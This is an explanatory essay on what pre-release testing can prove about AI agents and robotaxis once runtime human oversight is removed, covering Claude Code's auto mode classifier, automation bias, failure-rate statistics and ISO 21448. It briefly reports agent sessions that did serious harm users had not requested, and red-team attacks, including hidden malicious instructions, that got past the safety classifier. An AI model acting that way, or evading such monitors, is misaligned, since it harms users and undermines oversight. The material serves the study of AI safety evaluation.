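# What Inspecting an AI Model Before Deployment Can and Cannot Establish Without Runtime Human Oversight

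## What does it mean to inspect a model instead of watching its decisions?

Inspecting an AI system before deployment means testing or examining its general behaviour or its internals, and finishing that work before the system is put to use. Runtime human oversight means that a person watches the system's individual decisions while it runs and can stop or change them. Engineers have long combined the two, but developers increasingly inspect a system, release it, and let it act with nobody checking each decision. Robotaxis work this way, and so do many AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser, a code environment or an email account to carry out tasks in many steps.

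Inspecting a model means assessing how it tends to behave across the situations it is likely to meet, while overseeing it means judging individual actions, such as whether a car should turn now or a program should delete a particular file. A person in the driver's seat can stop a bad turn without knowing how often the car makes them. Whoever approves the car to run without a driver needs to know how often, and has to infer it from situations sampled in advance.

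Uber's planned robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area shows the change from a watched system to an unwatched one. The cars are Lucid Gravity SUVs with self-driving technology from Nuro. In October 2025, human drivers still operated the test cars by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that from December 2025 Nuro tested around the clock with a safety operator in the driver's seat. Nuro also ran large-scale simulations and sent cars without drivers around a closed course in Las Vegas to test pedestrian encounters and right-of-way violations. On 24 November 2026 the companies announced that they had begun testing on public roads with nobody behind the wheel. They plan to carry paying passengers in early 2027. Other driverless services already operate in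 some cities, according to Domonoske and Schmitz's *Are robotaxis finally here?* (2026).

While the operator was in the car, they could take the wheel when the software made a mistake. With the operator gone, the same mistake runs its course unless another part of the car catches it. The car is now what the industry calls an automated driving system in the full sense, meaning hardware and software that do all the driving within permitted conditions, with no human driver on watch. A year of supervised driving shows how the software and the operator performed together, so to learn how the software would have done alone, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened each time the operator stepped in.

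Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, changed in a similar way in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, in March the agent by default asked its user to approve every file it wrote and every shell command it ran. From 14 August, new sessions on the main individual and team plans started in "auto mode", in which a classifier (a separate automated check) reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. Anthropic justified the switch with tests it had finished beforehand, so trust in the classifier came from inspection.

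### In, on and over the loop

Engineers describe a human's role in an automated system as in, on or over the loop. A human *in* the loop has to decide before the system acts, like the Claude Code user who approves a command. A human *on* the loop watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when something goes wrong, like Nuro's safety operator. A human *over* the loop sets the goals, permissions and limits and reviews results in bulk, without seeing individual decisions as they happen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "in the loop" more broadly, for any active participation, including giving feedback and labelling data. Runtime human oversight, as defined above, includes people in or on the loop but not people over it.

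Users of coding agents tend to move from approving each action to watching the agent work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from late 2025 and early 2026, when step-by-step approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets these trends as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when it matters. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the same approach among software engineers, who stay nearby but mostly uninvolved and rely on automated tests for verification.

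That reading may be too generous. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). These interruptions show users directing the work, and are weak evidence that anyone was watching for danger during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

### Why the reviewer drops out

Agents are hard to watch, first, because they produce reasoning, commands and file changes faster than their users can read them. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the median stayed near 45 seconds. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex,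 where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Robotaxi companies also have a commercial reason to avoid constant supervision, since they save no wages if every vehicle needs an operator inside.

In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that workload is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to get the work done and supervise the agent at the same time. Under that load, people take shortcuts. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests. Over time, the skills needed for supervision also fade from disuse. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the operator is least practised when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that training can create a feedback loop. If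 the model's developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, then tired users' approvals reward the model for confident, skimmable summaries that lead to more approvals.

Some of these links are better supported than others. The paper reviews other people's evidence and contains no new experiment. Its case for long-term loss of skill relies partly on self-reports and on early work, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. It proposes the training loop as a mechanism without having observed it. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan that is already under way.

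Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human reviewers, with enforced breaks, rotation, and planted errors that reveal whether a reviewer is still paying attention. One of their reasons is that testing before release is not enough on its own, because nobody can list every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, and most companies that deploy agents cannot afford thorough testing of long tasks. If they are right about both reviewers and testing, removing the reviewer sacrifices less protection than one might expect, but it leaves inspection to provide more assurance than it can.

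The best data on routine approval come from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure means little by itself, since most prompts concern harmless commands. So Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had let through, so the two checks together would have stopped 943.

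The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer guarding a live customer database might do better than 13.6%. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers got worse during a session. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. By contrast, when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that human review works better on a few large choices than on hundreds of small ones.

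### The human check was never perfect

Doubts about human review are older than AI agents. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend such oversight in fields such as criminal justice and child welfare. Nearly all of them assumed that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the research does not support. People show automation bias, which means they defer to an automated system by failing to act when it raises no alert or by following its advice despite contrary evidence. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges erred in the other direction and often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Training did not remove automation bias, and explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made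 people trust wrong answers more. Green's survey also includes a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

Green also argues that requiring a human signature gives false comfort and shifts the blame from the agency that bought the algorithm to the clerk who approved its output. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence, and win public approval before they adopt it. This approach relies heavily on a decision made in advance, although Green does not want governments to depend on unsupervised algorithms.

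Most of this research concerns people who receive a single recommendation, and supervising an agent through a long task is harder. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act nevertheless requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, found no settled way to test whether such oversight works. The fair comparison for an unwatched system is therefore a system with a busy, half-attentive reviewer.

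### Four kinds of safety claim

"The system is safe" can mean several things, and they call for very different evidence. An existence claim holds that a system can do, or has done, a certain thing. A rate claim holds that failures occur less often than a stated frequency under stated conditions. A worst-case claim holds that a failure will not occur on any input the system may meet. A comparative claim holds that the system is no worse than some reference, usually a human or its own last version. Take a coding agent that might delete data nobody asked it to delete:

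| Kind of claim | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The agent can delete a customer database unasked | One well-documented case |
| Rate | It does so in fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary sessions | Many trials that resemble ordinary use, and a reliable way to recognise a failure |
| Worst-case | It never does so, whatever files, instructions or web pages it meets | A proof that covers every input, or a barrier such as an account with no power to delete |
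| Comparative | It does so no more often than the developer it replaces | Failure counts for both, under the same conditions |

One bad run establishes the existence claim that a model can fail in a certain way, and refutes the worst-case claim that it never does. No number of good runs can establish the worst-case claim, because the next input may cause a failure. Good runs can support a rate claim about how often the model fails, but only for conditions like those of the test. The number of runs needed grows quickly as the claimed failure rate falls, which is why the test mileages quoted for driverless cars are so large.

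Anthropic's evidence for auto mode includes several of these kinds. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built attacks that the classifier missed, which established an existence claim, that dangerous actions can get through. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo built those attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against treating the figure as the miss rate in real traffic. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent would read, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a worst case because it covers only 72 distinct situations.

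Anthropic's main claim was that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Such a comparison avoids having to define how safe is safe enough, but it means little if the reference is weak. Reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and auto mode, with an 89% catch rate, still let 116 through. A fair comparison also requires the same conditions for both, as in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic's data from real use are weaker in this respect. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4% in auto mode. But users largely chose their own mode, and if the flagging picked up different kinds of session in each, the two percentages are not directly comparable.

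### Stating the conditions and making the case

A claim about a rate is meaningful only if it states the conditions under which the rate holds. Carmakers state such conditions in an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and tasks for which they built the system. Nuro's permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles sets similar limits. Electrek reported that it allows driverless testing in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night. Limits like these reduce what an inspector has to check, because nobody has to show that a car can handle a mountain pass in snow if it will never drive on one. General-purpose AI has no comparable limits. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect that such models will often be released widely to many users who put them to open-ended uses.

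The same authors describe a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its four parts are objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The burden of proof is on the developer, since reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer has to explain why the test results imply an acceptable risk, not just report that the best available tests came out well.

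In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the chance that a model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. No one can measure that chance directly, so the illustrative safety case relies on the claim that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence for this claim is capability tests and reports from outside experts who attack the model. The difficulty lies in inferring such a low probability from that evidence. Critics of safety cases in older industries say that they give a false sense of assurance, and Green makes a similar criticism of human sign-off. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do.

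A safety case can also rely on protections that operate after release. The illustration includes an AI assistant that monitors how people use the model and flags suspected misuse to staff. Without runtime human oversight, a system can still have automatic safeguards like this, which can block an action or stop a car. The developer can also monitor the system in service, collecting and acting on data about its behaviour across all its copies rather than reviewing each decision. People can still review some actions, too. Anthropic, for example, still advises users of auto mode to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

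## How many clean test runs does a claim about failure rates need?

Suppose a developer gives an agent n test tasks and it fails none of them. A high failure rate is then implausible, because an agent that failed often would probably have failed at least once, but the rate may still not be zero. A short calculation gives the highest rate still compatible with the clean run.

If a model fails each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis under which the observed result would have a probability of 5% or less, so a clean run of n tasks rules out every p for which (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. At the boundary, taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p for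 small p, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

At 95% confidence, 300 tasks without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1 in 100, and 3,000 support "under 1 in 1,000". Each tenfold cut in the claimed rate needs ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence to 99% takes fewer extra tests, since it only moves the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to 4.6/n, where n is the number of tasks. A single failure during the run moves the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

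Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of test campaigns of this length would finish without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before testing began. The formula applies only if the trials are independent, the tasks resemble those in real use, the testers notice every failure, and the system stays the same afterwards.

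### How many miles for a car?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Waymo has since driven far more, but mostly in commercial service, after the decision to release.

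The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If people do die, the death rate has to be estimated from the number of deaths. The relative uncertainty of a count of x events is roughly 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

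Showing that the cars are *safer* than human drivers is harder still when the difference is small. If they really cause 20% fewer deaths, 5 billion miles give only an even chance of detecting the improvement, and an 80% chance takes 11 billion. For a 5% improvement, the figure rises to 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and reported crashes are far more common, so they need fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock calculated:

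| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

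The human death rate changes over time, though all of these figures treat it as fixed. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, with a jump during the pandemic. At 1.4, the zero-death requirement falls to about 214 million miles, so software can pass the test more easily when human drivers have a bad year. The result also depends on the comparison chosen. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering one, such as driving in low-risk conditions against human averages that include high-risk ones.

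### Aircraft software met the problem first

Engineers had reached similar conclusions about aircraft in the early 1990s. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures in civil airliners to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system meant to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, which is more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

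Developers usually fix the fault behind each failure and test again, so they may try to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as its programmers removed six bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required level, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems that the paper cites, about a third of the faults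 each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

In Littlewood and Strigini's simpler statement of the zero-failure result, if an assessor starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will survive another t hours is one half. To expect a million failure-free hours after a thousand hours of testing, the assessor essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before testing starts.

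Several imperfect systems could together reach a low failure rate if they failed independently. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, at least two of them will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish this independence by testing, since that would require observing the very rare joint failures. Knight and Leveson had already cast doubt on it by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and finding many more joint failures than independence predicts. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle correctly.

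The human and automated checks in Anthropic's study of permission prompts didn't fail independently either. The paid testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, but would have caught about 16 if the failures had been independent. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore have overstated how much the human check added.

### Starting from prior evidence

Most developers already have some evidence about their system before testing, from design reviews, simulations and experience with similar products. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few people can justify such a distribution in detail, and when the tests produce no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the analyst's choice of distribution.

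*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method now called conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require the assessor to specify a full prior distribution. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion after testing, and the assessor claims no more than that conclusion.

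*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to RAND's question. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case that fits this belief, there is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is slightly worse than a human. Those are odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the road test only has to slightly more than double the odds. A record of 69 million miles without a death is enough, because the safer car would almost certainly achieve it and the worse car would do so slightly less than half the time.

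With only 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and testing has to multiply them by 171. This takes 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million, so the method can lengthen testing as well as shorten it.

The saving in the first case comes entirely from the prior belief, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car, is separate from the machine-learning software, and can be verified by conventional means. A developer's track record could also help, but only to a limited extent. In the simple model that Littlewood and Strigini use, an assessor who starts from ignorance and sees n successes in n projects should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% this way takes eight earlier projects that all met the same goal, and nobody had eight fleets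 of cars proven to be 100 times safer than human drivers.

One death during testing would also raise the requirement sharply. With the same 90% belief, the formula from Zhao and colleagues implies an increase from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the ordinary calculation implies an increase from 275 million to about 435 million. The first increase is so large because a death would be very surprising if the car were as safe as the assessor hoped. However many clean miles the car drives, the method never supports a claim that it is safer than the original target, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that it is.

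Even a fairly confident assessor should worry about the remaining doubt. Strigini (2025) considers someone who is 90% sure that the probability of a mishap is one in ten million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in a hundred. Averaged over both possibilities, the probability is about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% doubt, so a design improvement that only lowered the one-in-ten-million figure would hardly change the average.

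One response is to release the system gradually. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose starting on a small scale, where even modest confidence in the system's safety is enough to expect few mishaps, and expanding as it continues to operate safely. This is a sensible way to collect the missing evidence, but most of that evidence comes after deployment has begun.

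### Can minor crashes stand in for deaths?

Counting something more common than deaths also reduces the number of test miles needed. Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND study. Seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. By Bishop's reading of RAND's graph, a million miles would be enough to show a crash rate at least as good as that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that distance in a year if each drove 10,000 miles.

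This works for crashes, but estimating deaths this way requires assuming that software has the same ratio of deaths to crashes as human drivers. RAND's figures imply about one death for every 174 reported crashes among human drivers. A self-driving car that brakes early in city traffic but sometimes misjudges a stationary lorry on a motorway might have far fewer crashes but many more deaths per crash.

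Evidence from human drivers suggests that the ratio is unreliable, because minor and severe crashes are often different kinds of events. Kidd and McCartt (2015), in *The relevance of crash type and severity when estimating crash risk*, examined 1,465 crashes from a large study of everyday American driving. Rear-end collisions made up 48% of the severe crashes but only 12% of the minor ones, while cars leaving the road accounted for 13% of the severe crashes and 64% of the minor ones. Software that was good at staying on the road could therefore greatly reduce minor crashes but do much less to reduce severe ones. Knipling and af Wählberg (2019), in *The Heterogeneity Principle*, reject the general practice of drawing conclusions about serious crashes from minor ones or near misses, because the causes differ by both crash type and severity.

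Minor and severe injuries in automated car crashes also seem to be associated with different conditions. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of injury severity in these crashes, links minor injuries to encounters with moving road users in ordinary city traffic, and the most severe outcomes more closely to speed and road type. It recommends a dedicated review of crashes on faster roads, even when there are few of them.

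Near-crashes happen roughly 10 to 15 times as often as crashes, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, which says they could be a powerful tool if researchers can validate them. But validating them as a predictor of deaths requires data on deaths, which is scarce. Injuries are probably the best compromise, because they matter in their own right and a few million miles of driving can put a bound on their rate. Minor crashes are more useful as an early warning, since a bad record is a reason to stop even if a good one proves little about deaths.

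### The same arithmetic for agents

AI agents have a large advantage over cars because their tests can run quickly and in parallel. Butler and Finelli noted that very low failure rates can be measured when a system receives few inputs in service and each takes very little time to test. They dismissed this point for flight control, where inputs arrive ten or more times a second, but it matters more for agents. If a task takes five minutes, 10,000 copies of an agent can finish 3 million tasks in 25 hours.

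Suppose an agent completes 3 million test tasks without a serious failure. The 3/n bound then supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails seriously in fewer than one in a million tasks. That rate is reassuring for a single user, but if the agent performs 10 million tasks a day, it still allows about 10 serious failures daily. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, an assessor with no other evidence should expect an even chance of at least one failure in the next 3 million tasks, or about the first seven hours of service.

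The developer would need 30 million clean tasks to support a claim of less than one failure a day, and about 11 billion to support a claim of less than one a year. The number of tests needed grows with the scale of deployment, so evidence good enough for a pilot can be far too weak for a general release of the same agent. Developers can try to extrapolate to rare model behaviours from smaller tests, but this requires further assumptions about how the behaviours are distributed.

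A failure rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per task. An agent may take 200 steps to finish a task, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. If each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one during the task is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. At 10 million tasks a day, that is about 20,000 tasks with a serious failure. For no more than one task in a million to have a serious failure, each step could fail no more than about once in 200 million times.

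Real agents don't fit this formula exactly. An agent may notice a wrong step and reverse it, which makes the true failure rate per task lower than the formula predicts. It may also build on a mistake for the next 50 steps, so that one error leads to many. This is a good reason to test whole tasks of realistic length and count failures per task, instead of extrapolating from short tests.

Someone also has to check the results, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that deciding whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. At one minute per task, human reviewers would need 50,000 hours to check 3 million tasks. Developers will mostly use automated checkers instead, and any failure a checker misses counts as a success.

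### What breaks the bound

If the checker recognises only a fraction s of failures, a clean result supports a bound of 3/(s × n) instead of 3/n. A checker that catches half of them doubles the bound. One with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers would weaken a bound of 1 in a million to about 7 in a million. If the checker cannot recognise a whole class of failure, a clean run puts no limit on how often that class occurs. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the means of recognising failures more important.

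Test records can also lack necessary detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that triggers an override of a car's normal driving software. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger, but some logs don't record which kind of failure occurred. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. When the monitor does intervene, engineers also have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, as they do when a safety operator takes the wheel, and they may get it wrong.

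Test runs provide less evidence when their results are correlated. If Trajectory Labs' 720 unsuccessful attacks on auto mode are treated as independent trials, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.4%. But if repeating a scenario nearly always gives the same result, the evidence is closer to 72 trials, one for each scenario, and the bound is about 4%. Even that bound applies only to attacks that resemble the 72 scenarios, and an attacker can look for one that doesn't. The same correlation problem arises when a developer turns 3,000 task templates into 3 million tasks by changing names and dates.

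When tests may not be independent, a long clean run can even lower confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but is not certain that the tests are independent. At first, clean tests raise the assessor's confidence. But a system that failed once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly have failed within a million independent tests, so a clean run that long may be better explained by tests that are too easy or failures that nobody detects. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, further clean tests then lower confidence in the system. This doesn't happen if the assessor has good reason to think the software may contain no faults. That can be plausible for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant,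 but is much less plausible for machine-learning software.

Changes to the system are a more ordinary problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that testing in support of a reliability claim use the same version of the software. Koopman notes that every update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate the earlier experience. Assessors can keep some of the old evidence, but only with a strong argument that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that after a self-driving car has driven 69 million clean miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% sure the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles with it. An assessor who is only 80% sure needs 170 million, more than twice the original test. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

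Fixing a fault also changes the system, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make it. Anyone who sees only the final, clean campaign after repeated rounds of testing and fixing will be too confident. A system with a true failure rate of 3/n has a 5% chance of passing a campaign of n tests. If its developer runs 14 campaigns and the fixes between them achieve nothing, the chance that at least one is clean is about even.

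The hardest condition to meet is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose that one real task in 10,000 is of a kind missing from the test set, and that the agent fails on 5% of these. At 10 million tasks a day, this causes 50 failures a day, five times what the bound allowed, and 3 million clean tests would not have revealed them. Three million tasks drawn at random from real use would have included about 300 of these tasks and roughly 15 failures. But before release there is no real use to draw from, so developers have to build tests from what they expect users to do.

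## How do carmakers argue about dangerous situations nobody has thought of?

Carmakers also have to build many of their tests from situations they expect, but others keep arising on public roads. Their main guide to this problem is ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm from a car in which nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken sensors and software that departs from its design.

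ISO (2022), the international standards body, traces this kind of harm to "functional insufficiencies". Engineers may have left a situation out of the car's specification, or the sensors and software may not be good enough to handle it. Such a weakness can stay hidden until a "triggering condition" on the road exposes it. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) gives the example of a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. A self-driving car that doesn't recognise the ice follows at its usual distance. If the ice slides off, the car is too close, and the ice may injure the people inside even though every component worked as designed.

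### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios, meaning types of situation, by whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely:

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have identified the scenario | Area 1: known, safe | Area 2: known, unsafe |
| Developers have not identified it | Area 4: unknown, safe | Area 3: unknown, unsafe |

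If nobody has thought about ice, the truck belongs in area 3. It moves to area 2 when an engineer or test driver notices the problem, and to area 1 once the car reliably keeps a longer distance. The developer can also restrict where the car drives, for example by keeping it off motorways in freezing weather. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) applies the same steps to scenarios that AI agents write for navigation software in simulation. A layout found to make the software break a safety limit counts as an area 3 discovery. Engineers then treat it as area 2 until a fix moves it to area 1.

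*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) summarises the process clause by clause. Engineers specify the system, list the ways it could behave dangerously, and decide how much residual risk (the risk left after all corrections) they would accept. They then look for weaknesses and triggering conditions, change the design where necessary, and start again. When the design looks sound, they test it in the known scenarios, gather evidence about unknown ones, and argue for release. After release they have to monitor the fleet, partly to check whether their estimate of the residual risk was right.

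### What the standard leaves to the developer

For unknown scenarios, ISO 21448 requires evidence that the residual risk meets the acceptance criterion set by the developer. Recommended methods include driving on real roads to find new scenarios and testing a fleet over a long period. The standard sets no fixed risk limit or minimum mileage, and Betschinske and colleagues report that there is no wide agreement on how much testing is enough.

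The developer also chooses the principle behind the criterion. It can require the car to be safer than human drivers, or at least as good as comparable systems already in use. It can also argue that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonable. These principles can lead to very different targets for the same car. Putze adds that the criterion may be qualitative, and that the binding part of ISO 21448 contains few requirements compared with other standards.

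An annex gives an example for automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, so the example limits needless braking to the rate at which human drivers have such collisions. The annex calculates how likely dangerous behaviour is to lead to harm by multiplying several probabilities, each treated as depending only on the step before it. Putze objects to this simplification. In the ice example, the chance of injury once the ice falls also depends on how closely the car was following. Putze also criticises the assumption that field data will supply these probabilities.

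ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, written before the standard's final edition, also notes that the draft gave no details on how to combine simulation with test tracks and real driving, which the industry body's experts considered crucial.

Some of this freedom is reasonable, because the standard applies to everything from emergency braking to fully driverless cars, and no single mileage would suit them all. But readers can learn little about risk from a claim to comply with ISO 21448 unless they also see the criterion and the evidence. ISO lists the standard as due for revision.

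### Known risk plus unknown risk

An argument about residual risk has to cover both the scenarios on the developer's list and those missing from it:

Total risk = Σ (exposure × crash probability × severity) over known scenarios + risk from unknown scenarios

Exposure is how often a scenario occurs per mile, crash probability is the chance that the car crashes in that scenario, and severity is the expected harm from such a crash. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to estimate these factors for known scenarios. Developers can estimate exposure from recordings of ordinary driving and the other two factors from simulation.

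Suppose that another car cuts in sharply once every 50 miles, that the self-driving car crashes in one in a million of these cut-ins, and that 2% of the crashes cause a serious injury. Cut-ins then cause 0.02 × 0.000001 × 0.02 serious injuries per mile, or 0.04 per 100 million miles. The developer repeats this calculation for merges, crossings and every other scenario on the list, and adds up the results.

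A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to this total, however much harm it causes on the road. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite". Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, argue that gaps in developers' knowledge inevitably become gaps in the specification and then in the tests, so careful development can reduce the risk but never eliminate it. The driverless-truck developer Kodiak says its risk model rates the truck as riskier where evidence is missing, which leads its engineers to the scenarios they have explored least. This rule is sensible, but engineers still need some idea of where to look for missing scenarios.

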